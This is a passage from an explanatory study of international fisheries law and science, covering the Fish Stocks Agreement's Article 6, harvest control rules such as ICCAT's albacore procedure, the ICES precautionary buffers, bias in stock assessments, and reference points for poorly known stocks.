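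The distant-water States got rid of automatic moratoria and of the coastal State's power to prescribe emergency measures on its own. They also got most of the discretion that one of them had asked for in Couve's group, because reference points are specific to each stock and States choose the response. Article 6 also applies both inside and outside coastal States' zones. This had been contentious, and in March 1994 the United States complained that supporters of a binding text wanted a treaty that would "only apply to others".

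The coastal States' main gain was a binding text. In March 1994, several distant-water States had said this was unnecessary, citing the General Assembly's resolution against driftnets as proof that other means could work. Some delegates also argued that governments would compromise less if they knew the result would bind them. But a weak text carried risks for the distant-water States too, because Canada had hinted that it might unilaterally extend its jurisdiction over the high seas, and a year later it arrested a Spanish trawler in a dispute over turbot.

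The coastal States got more than they had asked for on scientific uncertainty. Article 6 bars States from using a lack of certainty as an excuse for inaction, whereas the coastal States' own draft did so only "where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage".

The annex's supporters lost the word "automatically" as well as the moratorium. The annex used the word three times, twice for thresholds (on newly discovered stocks and on existing fisheries) and once for closures. More than one delegation promoted the annex in March 1994, and Couve himself suggested that the conference could usefully adopt it. The Agreement does not use the word for either purpose. Drafting history is only a secondary guide to what a treaty means, and the annex was only a proposal. But States had the word in front of them and left it out, so it is hard to maintain that they accepted an automatic response.

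Thresholds were probably easier to accept because they left open how much catch States would have to give up. A moratorium meant giving up the whole catch, and under the 1993 draft that loss would have fallen on the distant-water fleets. A delegate who accepted a threshold did not know how high it would be or how large a cut would follow, and could expect his government to have a say in both. The Agreement left those questions to the RFMOs, where the same States would argue over them again for each stock.

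## How does a harvest control rule turn an estimate into a catch limit?

The Agreement leaves each RFMO to decide how much to cut fishing when a stock declines. An RFMO that adopts a harvest control rule makes that decision in advance, for every biomass that scientists might estimate.

ICCAT, the RFMO for Atlantic tunas, defined the parts of such a rule in its Recommendation 15-07, summarized in *A review of objectives, reference points, and performance indicators for management strategy* (Taylor, Miller and Duprey, 2024). The recommendation uses "limit", "target" and "threshold" in their usual senses, and adds that a threshold should be far enough from the limit to make a breach unlikely. An RFMO that sets a threshold also defines when a stock "approaches" its limit, which the Agreement does not.

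### The standard rule

The most common kind of rule has three parts:

- At or above the threshold, F = Ftarget.
- Between the threshold and the limit, F = Ftarget × (B − Blimit)/(Bthreshold − Blimit).
- At or below the limit, F = 0. There is no directed fishing, meaning fishing aimed at this stock, although boats may still catch a few by accident.

The catch limit is F × B. For the example stock, the limit stays at 200 and the target F at 0.16, but the threshold moves up from 400 to 500, which is BMSY. The rule then gives these results:

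| Estimated biomass | F | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.16 | 96 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 80 |
| 350 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 210 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, biomass falls by 42% and the catch by 71%, because below the threshold the fleets take a smaller share of a smaller stock. This also makes the catch limit sensitive to errors in the biomass estimate. If the true biomass is 350 and the estimate is 10% too high, the rule allows a catch of 38, about a third more than it would with the correct estimate.

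The sloping rule gives States less reason to dispute an estimate near the limit than the automatic closure that five coastal States proposed in 1993. Under that proposal, the catch would have differed by 34 between estimates of 210 and 190, compared with only about 1 under the sloping rule. The painful cuts come earlier under the sloping rule, while the stock is still well above its limit.

The rule also sets the pace of recovery. If the example stock starts at 200, it passes 500 after six years, compared with four years under a complete closure. The catch limit rises from zero in the first year to 76 in the sixth.

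### Limits on how fast the catch may change

Few fleets could easily absorb a 71% cut in one year. Many rules therefore include a stability clause, which limits how much the catch may change from one period to the next.

Suppose the clause for the example stock caps cuts to the catch limit at 25%. When biomass falls from 600 to 350, the catch limit drops from 96 to 72 instead of 28. Catching 72 from a stock of 350 gives an F of 0.21, which is above FMSY. The rule was designed to keep fishing safely below FMSY, but it now allows fishing above that level on a stock already well under BMSY.

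The damage depends on how fast the stock grows afterward. A stock of 350 normally grows by 91 a year, so it can recover even with a catch of 72, and the clause stops having any effect after two years. But if poor breeding caused the decline, growth may stay low for a while. If growth is half the normal rate and managers set the catch for three years at a time, the stock rises to 405 by the end of the third year with a catch of 28, but falls to 265 with a catch of 72.

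A steeper fall is worse. If the stock drops from 600 to 200, the rule alone would stop fishing, but the clause still allows a catch of 72. Normal growth at that size is only 64, so fleets that obeyed the rule exactly would push the stock further below its limit.

The clause has no effect in an ordinary year, because the rule calls for only a small change in the catch limit. It takes effect when the stock has changed a lot, so it prevents the full cut when a stock in steep decline most needs it. One remedy is to suspend the clause while the stock is below the threshold, as ICCAT did for north Atlantic albacore.

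### The north Atlantic albacore rule

According to ICCAT's *North Atlantic Albacore Management Strategy Evaluation*, scientists started work on a rule for this tuna in 2013, and the commission adopted an interim version in 2017, its first harvest control rule for any stock.

The full version, which ICCAT (2021) adopted as Recommendation 21-04, is a management procedure, meaning that it fixes the data and the assessment method as well as the formula. Scientists must use catches since 1930, five catch-rate indices from named fleets, and a specified surplus-production model. They then put the median estimates into the rule. A member that dislikes the resulting catch limit therefore can't simply ask for a different model.

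ICCAT defined the main values relative to BMSY and FMSY, so they are easy to apply to the example stock. They give the same limit, threshold and target.

| Part of the rule | Albacore | Example stock |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | BMSY | 500 |
| Limit | 40% of BMSY | 200 |
| Target F | 80% of FMSY | 0.16 |
| F at or below the limit | 10% of FMSY | 0.02 |
| Largest change in catch, at or above the threshold | 25% up, 20% down | Same |
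| Largest change in catch, below the threshold | No restriction | Same |
| Highest catch allowed | 50,000 tonnes | None set |

Between the limit and the threshold, the formula is

F = (−0.367 + 1.167 × B/BMSY) × FMSY

At a biomass of 350, which is 70% of BMSY, this gives an F of 0.09 and a catch limit of 31. The limit is higher than the standard rule's 28 because the albacore line slopes down to 10% of FMSY rather than to zero.

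ICCAT says it set this minimum to keep enough catch for scientific monitoring. All five indices come from fishing boats, so a complete closure would cut off the information managers need to decide when to reopen. When the example stock is at its limit, the minimum catch is 4 and growth is 64, so the catch would hardly slow a recovery. ICCAT can set the catch lower if scientists think a smaller one would be enough for monitoring.

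Reopening the fishery is harder than shutting most of it down. A median estimate at or below the limit is enough to require "severe management actions" immediately. Before fishing can rise above the minimum again, ICCAT must have a rebuilding programme, and the biomass must exceed the limit "with a high probability". The recommendation does not give a number for "high".

The restrictions on change apply only at or above the threshold, so if the stock falls from 600 to 350, the full cut takes effect at once. Above the threshold, the 20% restriction does much less harm. If the example stock falls from 700 to 520, the formula lowers the catch from 112 to 83, but the restriction holds it at 90, which is an F of 0.17 and still under FMSY.

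But suspending the clause at the threshold creates a small step in the catch limit. After a catch of 112, an estimate of 501 gives a limit of 90, while an estimate of 499 gives 80. States with large quotas have some reason to argue about which side of the threshold the stock is on.

ICCAT sets the catch limit for three years at a time. The assessment uses data up to the previous year at best, so by the third year the limit is based on data that is at least four years old. The ceiling of 50,000 tonnes guards against inaccurate assessments by capping the total catch even when the formula would allow more.

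So far, applying the rule has meant raising the catch limit. The limit rose in 2017 and again in 2020, when the stock was assessed as having a 98.4% chance of being neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing. ICCAT (2023) then raised it by the maximum 25%, from 37,801 to 47,251 tonnes, for 2024–2026. In November 2026, ICCAT updated the procedure and set the limit at 50,000 tonnes a year until 2029, according to Europa Press' *La Xunta destaca que los acuerdos del ICCAT dan "estabilidad" a la*. Orain's *El Gobierno Vasco valora positivamente el aumento de de cuotas de Bonito* (2026) describes this as the highest amount that the management plan permits.

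The two latest limits were therefore at one of the rule's maximums, and managers have not had to use its sloping part. States find it much easier to follow a formula when it lets them catch more fish. The albacore case shows that a large RFMO can agree on a complete rule and apply it repeatedly, but it is weak evidence that the members would accept a deep cut.

The boats' catch in a given year can also differ from the catch limit, because countries may carry over unused quota, up to 25% of their initial allocation. Orain gives Spain's quota for 2027 as 23,664 tonnes, but with carry-over its fleet may catch about 29,254 tonnes.

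### Rules driven directly by an index

Managers can also base the catch limit on an index from research surveys or catch rates instead of a biomass estimate. ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for North Atlantic Albacore* describes two candidate rules of this kind. Both average the last two years of each of six catch-rate series, then combine the results into a single number with a geometric mean.

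One candidate keeps the catch nearly constant. The catch limit is 42,000 tonnes as long as the index is at or above 0.91, its value in 2010, when spawning biomass was above the level that produces MSY. Below that, the catch limit falls in proportion:

catch limit = 42,000 × index/0.91

An index of 0.80 gives a catch limit of about 36,900 tonnes. An index of 0.60 would give 27,700, but this candidate rule has a stability clause that limits changes to 15% when the index is below 0.91. If the previous limit was 42,000, the new one could be no lower than 35,700. The clause therefore applies in the same circumstances where the adopted albacore rule removes its own restriction on changes.

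The other candidate changes the catch limit in fixed steps. Its reference value is 1, the index in 2012. If the index is within 15% of that value, the limit stays the same. If the index is above that range, the limit goes up by 15%, and if it is below, the limit goes down by 15%. The cut is the same whether the index has dropped by a fifth or by two-thirds. Halving the catch would take five cuts, and with one decision every three years, the last would come twelve years after the first.

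Index rules are attractive because they leave less to dispute, since nobody has to agree on how fast the stock grows or how large it was before fishing began. Taylor and colleagues point out that many index rules have no threshold. The drawback is that managers depend entirely on the index. If better equipment keeps catch rates high while the stock shrinks, the rule will keep the catch high too.

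Under the near-constant candidate, the catch falls when the index does, unlike the fixed catch that ruined the example stock. It is hard to work out on paper whether the catch falls soon enough, which is the main reason to simulate a rule before adopting it.

### Testing a rule by simulation

Management strategy evaluation is a trial of a rule on many simulated stocks. The need for it is clear even with the example stock. Suppose its growth rate r might be 0.3 instead of 0.4. BMSY is still 500, but FMSY is now 0.15. If scientists always estimate the biomass correctly, the standard rule eventually leads to these results:

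| Target F | True r | Biomass | Actual F | Catch | Biomass at least BMSY and F at most FMSY? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 600 | 0.16 | 96 | Yes |
| 0.16 | 0.3 | 488 | 0.154 | 75 | No |
| 0.14 | 0.4 | 650 | 0.14 | 91 | Yes |
| 0.14 | 0.3 | 533 | 0.14 | 75 | Yes |

A target of 0.14 meets both conditions whichever growth rate, r, is correct. It lowers the yearly catch by 5 if r is 0.4 and by practically nothing if r is 0.3. Managers can choose it without knowing r, which they may never know accurately.

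A real evaluation must cover far more possibilities. Scientists first build operating models, each a plausible version of the stock. For the latest albacore tests, ICCAT scientists weighted the data in four ways. For each weighting, they ran 400 models with random values for natural mortality (deaths from causes other than fishing) and for how much the number of young fish varies from year to year. They discarded runs that were unrealistic or did not produce a stable answer, and kept 100 per weighting. Across the 400 models kept, natural mortality ranges from 0.15 to 0.53.

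Next, the computer generates the data that scientists would collect from each simulated stock. These data must contain realistic errors. For most of the albacore indices, the scientists made the errors persist, so an index that is too high one year is likely to be too high the next. A rule that copes well with random errors may do badly with persistent ones, because averaging two years no longer cancels them out.

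The rule then sets a catch limit using only the simulated data. The computer removes the catch from the simulated stock, lets the survivors grow and breed, and generates new data. For albacore this happens every three years from 2027 to 2057. The operating model tracks the true biomass throughout, but the rule never uses it.

Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish operational control points from reference points, which people often call by the same name. An operational control point is the estimated biomass at which a rule starts to reduce fishing. A reference point is the limit that managers want the stock to stay above, and its true value is known in every operating model. A rule can keep a stock above its limit even if the rule's formula doesn't include the limit.

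Finally, scientists compare the results with the objectives. The albacore tests use 15 performance indicators, covering the state of the stock, its safety, the catch, and how much the catch changes. ICCAT's main objective is at least a 60% probability that biomass is above BMSY and F is below FMSY. Scientists call this combination the green quadrant, after its colour on their standard chart.

Stability clauses did better in these tests than the worked example would suggest. The European Union's *Explanatory note to draft recommendation by ICCAT on conservation and management measures* (2021) reports that the albacore rule still met the objective when increases were capped at 25% and decreases at 20% at any biomass above the limit. Sudden falls from well above the threshold to well below it are probably uncommon in the simulations, so the clause seldom does much harm.

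That counts in favour of such clauses, but the objective is not strict. A rule can pass even if the stock is outside the green quadrant up to 40% of the time, and because results are averaged over many years, it can also pass despite a few disastrous ones. Managers therefore need a separate test of safety. In March 2026, ICCAT's managers asked for no more than a 15% probability that albacore would be below its limit (ICCAT 2026).

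They also asked scientists to check the existing rule under the new models. In preliminary results from April 2026, an updated version kept the stock in the green quadrant 91% of the time. The near-constant catch of 42,000 tonnes also met the 60% objective, but the step rule did not. The scientists thought the size of its steps might be the cause and suggested using more than two years of index values.

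A simulation can only test for problems that someone has included. The albacore team planned separate trials in which the stock produces 20% fewer young or varies 20% more, and the managers asked for tests of possible climate change effects. If the real ocean behaves in a way that none of the models covers, a good score is weak evidence that the rule will work. The albacore procedure has a clause for such exceptional circumstances.

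### Does a fixed rule reduce bargaining?

Supporters expect these rules to reduce political pressure as well as scientific mistakes. A management procedure lets an RFMO decide in advance and avoid a long debate when a stock is in trouble, according to SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC*. A report on Pacific albacore republished by Saving Seafood calls such rules best practice because they reduce commercial and political influence.

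The example stock shows why this could work. Without a rule, States would meet after the fall to 350 and argue over any catch between 28 and 96, each knowing roughly what a cut would cost its own fleet. The rule makes 28 the starting point, and a State that wants more has to persuade the others to abandon something they agreed to when the stock was healthy and the cut was only a possibility.

The reply is that negotiators will bargain over the choice of rule instead, and the albacore documents give some support to this. In the European Union's draft of 10 November 2021, the restrictions on change applied whenever biomass was above the limit. In its revised draft of 23 November, which ICCAT adopted, they applied only when biomass was at or above the threshold. If the example stock fell from 600 to 350, the first draft would allow a catch of 77 and the second a catch of 31. Neither draft gives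 a reason for the change, and the explanatory note attached to the second still describes the first version.

That revision made the rule stricter, so bargaining over a rule doesn't always weaken it. But members keep returning to the same subject. In March 2026, managers asked scientists to test a 10% restriction on changes in either direction, much tighter than the existing one. They also told scientists not to evaluate thresholds below BMSY, which ruled out one way of postponing cuts.

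States have plenty of room to negotiate over stability because it has no accepted standard. Taylor and colleagues found 16 measures of variability across the five tuna RFMOs, and large differences in how much change they allow. The choice of limits seemed to reflect each organization's history, culture and policy more than any consistent scientific basis. The researchers found a scientific description of that choice at only one of the five.

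Still, arguing about a rule is probably better than arguing about each year's catch. Scientists can simulate a proposed clause and show everyone how it would affect the stock, which is harder to do with a demand for another few thousand tonnes. The immediate stakes can also be lower. In 2023, every variant of the albacore rule under consideration hit the 25% maximum and gave the same catch limit of 47,251 tonnes, so no member could get a larger total for the next three years by holding out for a different variant.

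The rule also leaves members to negotiate how to divide the catch. In 2020 and again in 2023, ICCAT's members agreed to divide the albacore increase in proportion to existing limits, and both times they recorded that this did not set a precedent. So if the rule ever requires a cut, they will know the new total in advance but could still disagree about whose boats should catch less.

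## How sure must managers be that a limit has been crossed?

A harvest control rule sets the allowed catch for any estimate of the biomass, but the true biomass may be well above or below that estimate. Managers therefore have to decide how likely it must be that the biomass is below its limit before they act. Fisheries bodies have put quite different numbers on the "very low" risk that the Agreement allows.

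### From an estimate to a probability

Errors in biomass estimates tend to be proportional to the size of the stock, so scientists usually measure them on a logarithmic scale. An error of 0.2 on this scale means the logarithm of the true biomass follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the estimate for the example stock is 240, the true biomass has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 196 and 293.

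The limit for this stock is 200. The logarithms of 240 and 200 differ by 0.182, which is 0.91 standard deviations, and 18% of a bell curve lies further below its centre than that. So with an estimate 40 above the limit, there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that the stock is already below it. To bring the chance down to 5%, the estimate has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the limit:

200 × exp(1.645 × 0.2) = 278

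Managers who want to be 95% sure must therefore begin to act when the estimate falls to 278. This protects the stock better than waiting for an estimate of 200, but it also causes more false alarms:

| True biomass | Mistake | Chance if managers act at 200 | Chance if managers act at 278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Acting although the stock is above its limit | 2% | 35% |
| 190 | Not acting although the stock is below its limit | 40% | 3% |

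Moving the trigger makes one mistake less likely but the other more likely, while better data reduce both. If new surveys halved the error to 0.1, managers could wait until the estimate reached 236 and still be 95% sure that the limit had not been crossed. The chance of each mistake in the table would then be under 2%.

False alarms also do less harm if the response is gradual. The standard rule starts reducing F at 500, where the chance of being below the limit is negligible, and stops fishing at 200, where that chance is one-half. Rosenberg and Restrepo, in *Precautionary Management Reference Points and Management Strategies*, favour sloping rules partly for this reason. They add that managers could do without a single trigger and lower F as the probability of being below a precautionary level rises.

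### The ICES buffer

ICES, which advises governments on northeast Atlantic stocks, builds this calculation into its reference points. Blim is its limit for spawning biomass. Bpa, where "pa" stands for precautionary approach, is higher:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ is the error of the assessment on the logarithmic scale. If the estimate is exactly at Bpa, there is a 5% chance that the true biomass is below Blim. For the example stock, Blim is 200 and Bpa is 278. A less certain assessment has a larger σ and so a higher Bpa, which quantifies the Agreement's duty to be more cautious when information is uncertain.

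Fishing mortality has a similar pair, with Fpa below Flim. The two pairs can give different signals, and crossing a buffer leads to a cut only if managers have agreed that it should. In the catch advice for 2025, the Institute of Marine Research's *Northeast Arctic cod (ICES areas 1 and 2)* put the cod's spawning biomass above both Bpa and Blim, but its fishing mortality between Fpa and Flim. That rate was within the range in the Norwegian-Russian management plan, so the scientists advised a catch of up to 311,587 tonnes under the plan.

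ICES also uses 5% in a second test, which evaluates a fishing rate over many years rather than one year's estimate. ICES simulates fishing at FMSY and lowers the rate if the probability of the stock falling below Blim exceeds 5%. *An empirical review of ICES reference points*, which covers 79 stocks with good data, found several precautionary components in the ICES system, so the 5% figure alone does not show how cautious the final advice is.

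### How low is "very low"?

The tuna RFMOs generally accept more risk than ICES. Taylor and colleagues found that the RFMOs with a numerical standard required an 80% to 90% probability of staying above the limit. The last column below shows the trigger for the example stock under each standard, with an error of 0.2.

| Standard | Accepted chance of being below the limit | Estimate at which action begins |
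|---|---|---|
| ICES | 5% | 278 |
| Strictest in the tuna RFMOs' range | 10% | 258 |
| ICCAT, Atlantic bluefin | 15% | 246 |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, tropical tunas and albacore | 20% | 237 |

An estimate of 240 would be acceptable only under the last standard. The comparison is rough because the tuna bodies apply their percentages to simulations of a management procedure rather than to a single estimate. For some species, the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission gives no percentage and requires only a "high probability", and the commission for southern bluefin tuna has no limit reference point.

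A body can also combine a strict percentage with a lax limit. A body that sets the limit for the example stock at 200 and accepts a 20% risk acts at 237. One that sets the limit at 140 and accepts only a 5% risk acts at 195, so it lets the stock fall further despite its stricter percentage. Taylor and colleagues found that the tuna bodies tended to do the opposite, pairing the lower requirement of 80% with a more conservative limit.

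Two bodies with the same limit and the same percentage may still be running different risks. One may count how many simulated stocks are below the limit in the final year, while the other counts them in every year. They may also include different amounts of uncertainty in their simulations. Leaving out a source of error makes a stock look safer. For the example stock, an estimate of 258 carries a 10% risk if the error is 0.2 but a 26% risk if it is 0.4.

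How much risk of crossing a limit is reasonable depends on what happens to the stock below it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a stock that may never recover is a very different problem from one that produces fewer young for a while. The reasonable risk also depends on how quickly managers will respond. Rosenberg and Restrepo would accept a higher probability of crossing the limit if managers will cut quotas promptly than if they plan to reduce fishing gradually over twenty years.

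Rosenberg and Restrepo want managers to choose a number before they see the estimate. If managers reset it with every assessment, they will take higher risks when the stock is low to keep catches stable.

### What to assume about a shrinking stock

These probabilities concern how many fish are left. Managers also need to know how a depleted stock will respond, and they usually have few observations of it at low numbers. In many stocks, fewer adults means less competition, so more of each adult's young survive. Biologists call this compensation. It is included in the model of the example stock, in which the stock without fishing grows by 20% a year at a biomass of 500 and by 32% at 200.

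Recruitment, the number of young fish that join a stock each year, varies so much that its link with spawning biomass is often hard to see. Some managers and scientists therefore adopted the null hypothesis that there was no link, which they would keep until the data showed one. This assumption implies that a stock with fewer spawners will still produce as many recruits. Managers who rely on it can go on fishing until recruitment has already collapsed, which Rosenberg and Restrepo call "the antithesis of precaution".

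They propose the opposite null hypothesis, that recruitment falls in proportion to spawning biomass, so half the adults produce half the young. Managers should assume that the stock does not compensate for its decline until someone shows that it does.

Suppose the example stock is at 200 and fleets catch 64 a year. With compensation, growth is also 64 and the stock holds steady. Without it, growth stays at 20% of biomass, or 40, and the stock shrinks by 24 in the first year. Managers who wrongly assume compensation discover their mistake when the stock shrinks further, while those who wrongly assume none lose some catch and discover their mistake when the stock recovers faster than expected.

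Taken literally, though, the cautious assumption would rule out almost all fishing. An unfished stock only replaces itself, so if it could not compensate at all, any steady catch would wear it down. Rosenberg and Restrepo avoid this by working from the observed survival of young fish. One of their reference points is the fishing rate at which a stock with average observed survival just replaces itself. In effect, managers who use it assume that survival will not rise above that average as the stock declines. Rosenberg and Restrepo accept that this may sacrifice some yield from lightly fished stocks, because scientists have had little chance to see those stocks compensate.

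### Assessments that run too high

The calculations so far assume that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the assessment of the example stock runs 20% too high, an estimate of 278 corresponds to a biomass of about 232, and the chance that the stock is below the limit is about 23% instead of 5%. To bring that chance back to 5%, managers would have to act when the estimate fell to about 333.

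Rosenberg and Restrepo describe a "retrospective problem", in which some assessments consistently overestimate or underestimate the stock compared with later ones. The error may not become apparent for several years, after managers have already set the catches.

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, looked for this problem in 986 assessments of 230 stocks. They compared 756 estimates of spawning biomass, each for the final year of an older assessment, with the most recent assessment's estimate for the same year. They reasoned that the most recent assessment should be the most accurate on average because it uses the longest run of data. To compare stocks of different sizes, they divided each biomass by the highest in the stock's record, which stood in for the unfished level.

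The older assessments were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. The average overestimate was 11.5%, which would raise the risk at an estimate of 278 from 5% to about 14%. But 17% of the older estimates were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5% were more than double.

The errors were largest for collapsed stocks, where accuracy matters most. The study defines these as stocks below a tenth of their maximum, and estimates for them from 14 years earlier were about twice what they should have been. Estimates for healthy stocks were about a fifth too low. If a stock with a limit of 200 had fallen to 100, it would have appeared to be at 200, and managers would have thought it had only just reached its limit.

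Many assessments of overfished stocks also showed biomass rising in the last two years they covered, but later assessments showed no rise in those years. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries", which occur because the overestimate is concentrated in the latest year. If the example stock stays at 200 but the assessment puts the latest year at 260, the graph slopes upward, and managers may conclude that their existing measures are working.

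The study also suggests that scientists understate ordinary, unbiased error. Successive assessments' estimates for the same stock in the same year differed by an average factor of 1.40, far more than expected from the uncertainty reported within a single assessment. If the errors of the two assessments were independent, each would have an error of about 0.3. Successive assessments share much of their data, so the true figure is probably higher. With an error of 0.3, the example stock's buffer would have to rise from 278 to 328.

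One possible cause of the bias is the assumption about compensation. Early research suggested that a stock could remain fully productive at 20% of its unfished biomass. A later analysis of many stocks found little association between spawning biomass and recruitment, while a more recent one found that productivity fell when biomass dropped below half the unfished level. Because the evidence is divided, modellers have considerable freedom to choose an optimistic value. Edgar and colleagues did not test which models or assumptions produced the bias.

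After adjustment for bias, an estimated 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, compared with 13 in the latest assessments. The headline figure of 85% more collapsed stocks therefore represents only 11 additional stocks. The number below 20% of maximum biomass, a common limit, rose from 41 to 53. Most of the stocks in the sample are well studied and well managed, so the size of the bias in other stocks can't be estimated from this sample.

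### Is the bias real?

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) endorsed its central finding that current models overestimate productivity and recovery. Other scientists objected. In a press report republished by Saving Seafood, Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth called the findings "invalid", partly because the latest assessments may be as wrong as the earlier ones. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington said that many managers already check past assessments and correct for such errors.

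Cadrin's objection is strongest against the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks. Suppose two stocks are both at 40% of their maximum, as older assessments correctly estimated. If the latest assessments err in opposite directions, one stock appears to be at 35% and the other at 45%. The first is now classed as overfished, and its older estimate looks 14% too high. The second is classed as healthy, and its older estimate looks 11% too low, so random error alone has produced the contrast. Edgar and colleagues found much the same result when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, but this only partly answers the objection, because an error in the latest assessment can affect several years of its estimates.

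Random error should push as many estimates down as up, so it does not so easily explain why the older estimates were too high on average across all 230 stocks. The evidence for a modest general bias is therefore better than the evidence that estimates for collapsed stocks are typically double the true value.

In 2025, Froese and other scientists criticized the ICES assessments on similar grounds. According to *Why Europe's fisheries management needs a rethink*, from GEOMAR, the German research centre where Froese works, ICES repeatedly predicted recoveries that never happened. The Thünen Institute, a German federal research institute, noted in its response, *Has European fisheries management systematically failed*, that the group had selected several stocks as examples. Such examples can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

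Northeast Atlantic mackerel is an opposite case. FiskerForum (2026) reported that ICES's 2025 review of the assessment raised the estimated stock size and lowered the estimated fishing mortality. The estimates changed mainly because ICES adopted a new assumption about natural mortality. If more fish die of natural causes, there must have been more fish in the sea to produce the same catches. The trade publication concluded that fleets had not significantly overfished mackerel after all.

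Changes like this are not unusual. *A review of ICES assessment data and advice for selected fish stocks* found large revisions over a decade for three of its four stocks, generally because the methods had changed. Revisions may go up or down, so managers have good reason to check how earlier estimates of their own stock turned out, and to raise the trigger if those were consistently too high.

### Who makes the finding, and what if scientists disagree?

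It would be sensible for a scientific committee to estimate the risk and for the commission of member States to decide how much risk to accept, since science cannot settle that choice. FAO recommended that each reference point have an agreed means of verification, so that managers could act on it without negotiating.

ICCAT's albacore rule comes close to this, since severe cuts depend only on the scientists' median estimate. The standard of proof is also clear, because the true biomass is as likely to be below the median as above it.

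In the European Union, where ministers decide how much risk to accept, Froese's group would go further and give key parts of fisheries management to researchers independent of politics. According to the Thünen Institute, these researchers would set upper catch limits that politicians could not change. This would stop ministers from raising a catch limit above the advice, but it would not correct an assessment that was too optimistic. By GEOMAR's own account, the scientific estimates are partly to blame.

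An agreed method may matter more than which institution applies it. After ICES suspended Russia's participation in 2022, a joint Russian-Norwegian group took over the assessments of northeast Arctic cod and haddock. According to the Institute of Marine Research, the group kept to the methods and harvest control rules already agreed. The two countries therefore did not have to renegotiate how to determine whether a stock had crossed its limit.

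Scientists can agree on a method and still doubt its results. Hilborn (2024) disputed an assessment of quillback rockfish on the Pacific coast of the United States. The assessment showed the rate of fishing rising fivefold from 2014, while other inshore rockfish showed no overall trend, and it implied that boats had caught almost 60% of the quillback population in three years. Hilborn considered this implausible and argued that the data fitted a larger stock better.

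Hilborn (2024) listed three choices for the scientists reviewing the dispute: accept the assessment, rerun it with other assumptions, or admit that it was too uncertain and wait for a new one in 2025. For a shared stock, Article 6 would allow the last choice only if States did not use the wait as a reason to postpone conservation measures.

Rerunning an assessment can introduce bias even when everyone acts in good faith. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, identifies the review process as one source of such bias. If reviewers look harder for mistakes when an estimate is surprisingly low, they will correct more of the errors that make stocks look small than of those that make them look large. Even if each correction is justified, the resulting estimates will be too high on average. Edgar and colleagues suggest comparing several models and appointing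 an independent "red team" to develop pessimistic scenarios.

Managers can sometimes act without resolving a disagreement between models. Suppose one model estimates the example stock at 240 and another at 180, each with an error of 0.2. The chance of being below the limit is 18% under the first and 70% under the second. If managers act only when that chance exceeds one-half, their decision depends on which model they believe. If they accept a risk of no more than 5%, they have to act under either model.

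## What threshold applies when data are poor, and when may it be changed?

Many shared stocks have neither a usable biomass estimate nor a limit to compare it with. In such cases, paragraph 6 of Annex II requires States to set provisional reference points, and allows them to do so "by analogy to similar and better-known stocks". It also requires closer monitoring of the fishery, so that States can revise the provisional values as information improves.

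A State therefore cannot claim that a stock is too poorly known to have a limit. But the paragraph sets no deadline for the revision and does not specify how similar the other stock must be. It also does not require a borrowed value to be stricter than the original, although Article 6(2) calls for more caution when information is poor.

Information can also get worse. For skipjack tuna, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) relies partly on the catch rates of pole-and-line boats, and in some areas those boats are fishing less. WCPFC's *Reference Paper Related to Harvest Strategy Development for TCC22* (2026) identifies the loss of useful data as a risk to the future performance of the skipjack procedure.

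### Matching the limit to the data

The WCPFC chooses the type of limit according to how much scientists know:

| Level | Information | Limit | Stocks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extensive knowledge of biology and productivity | Values such as FMSY and BMSY | None |
| 2 | Good knowledge of biology and fisheries | 20% of unfished spawning biomass, or similar | Bigeye, yellowfin, South Pacific albacore |
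| 3 | Few data, or a highly variable environment | 20% of recent unfished biomass | Skipjack |

A threshold set as a fraction of unfished biomass depends little on the growth rate, unlike FMSY, so managers can use it when they know less about the stock.

The word "recent" in the last row matters if ocean conditions change. Suppose warmer water lowers the biomass that the example stock would reach without fishing from 1,000 to 700. A level 3 limit falls to 140, while a limit calculated from the original unfished level stays at 200. At a biomass of 170, the stock would be above the level 3 limit but below the other. Managers who choose a level 3 limit have agreed in advance to let it change with ocean conditions.

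Skipjack is in the lowest category but already has a full management procedure, which the WCPFC tested in thousands of simulations. Poor data or a variable environment may affect which limit managers choose, but need not stop them from agreeing on a rule.

### Do borrowed values protect a stock?

A borrowed value is only as good as the match between the two stocks. Suppose managers know nothing about the growth rate of a second stock, so they borrow the example stock's FMSY of 0.2 as its limit on fishing mortality, and the fleets fish right up to it. The second stock also has an unfished biomass of 1,000. It settles at these levels:

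| True r of the second stock | True FMSY | Biomass at the borrowed F of 0.2 | Biomass at half that F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 500 | 750 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 333 | 667 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 500 |

If the second stock grows half as fast as the first, fleets can wipe it out while staying within the borrowed fishing mortality limit. Halving that limit prevents this, but reduces the catch by a quarter if the two stocks turn out to be alike. Borrowing a biomass limit is safer in this model, because 20% of the unfished level is 40% of BMSY at every growth rate. The slower stock would still take longer to recover from that level.

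Neighbouring stocks of the same species can need different limits. One danger at low numbers is depensation, in which each adult leaves fewer surviving young as the stock shrinks, for example because predators take a larger share. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) found little evidence of depensation in the cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, but noted that the neighbouring stock south of Newfoundland looks different. Managers who applied the first stock's limit to the second could have set it too low.

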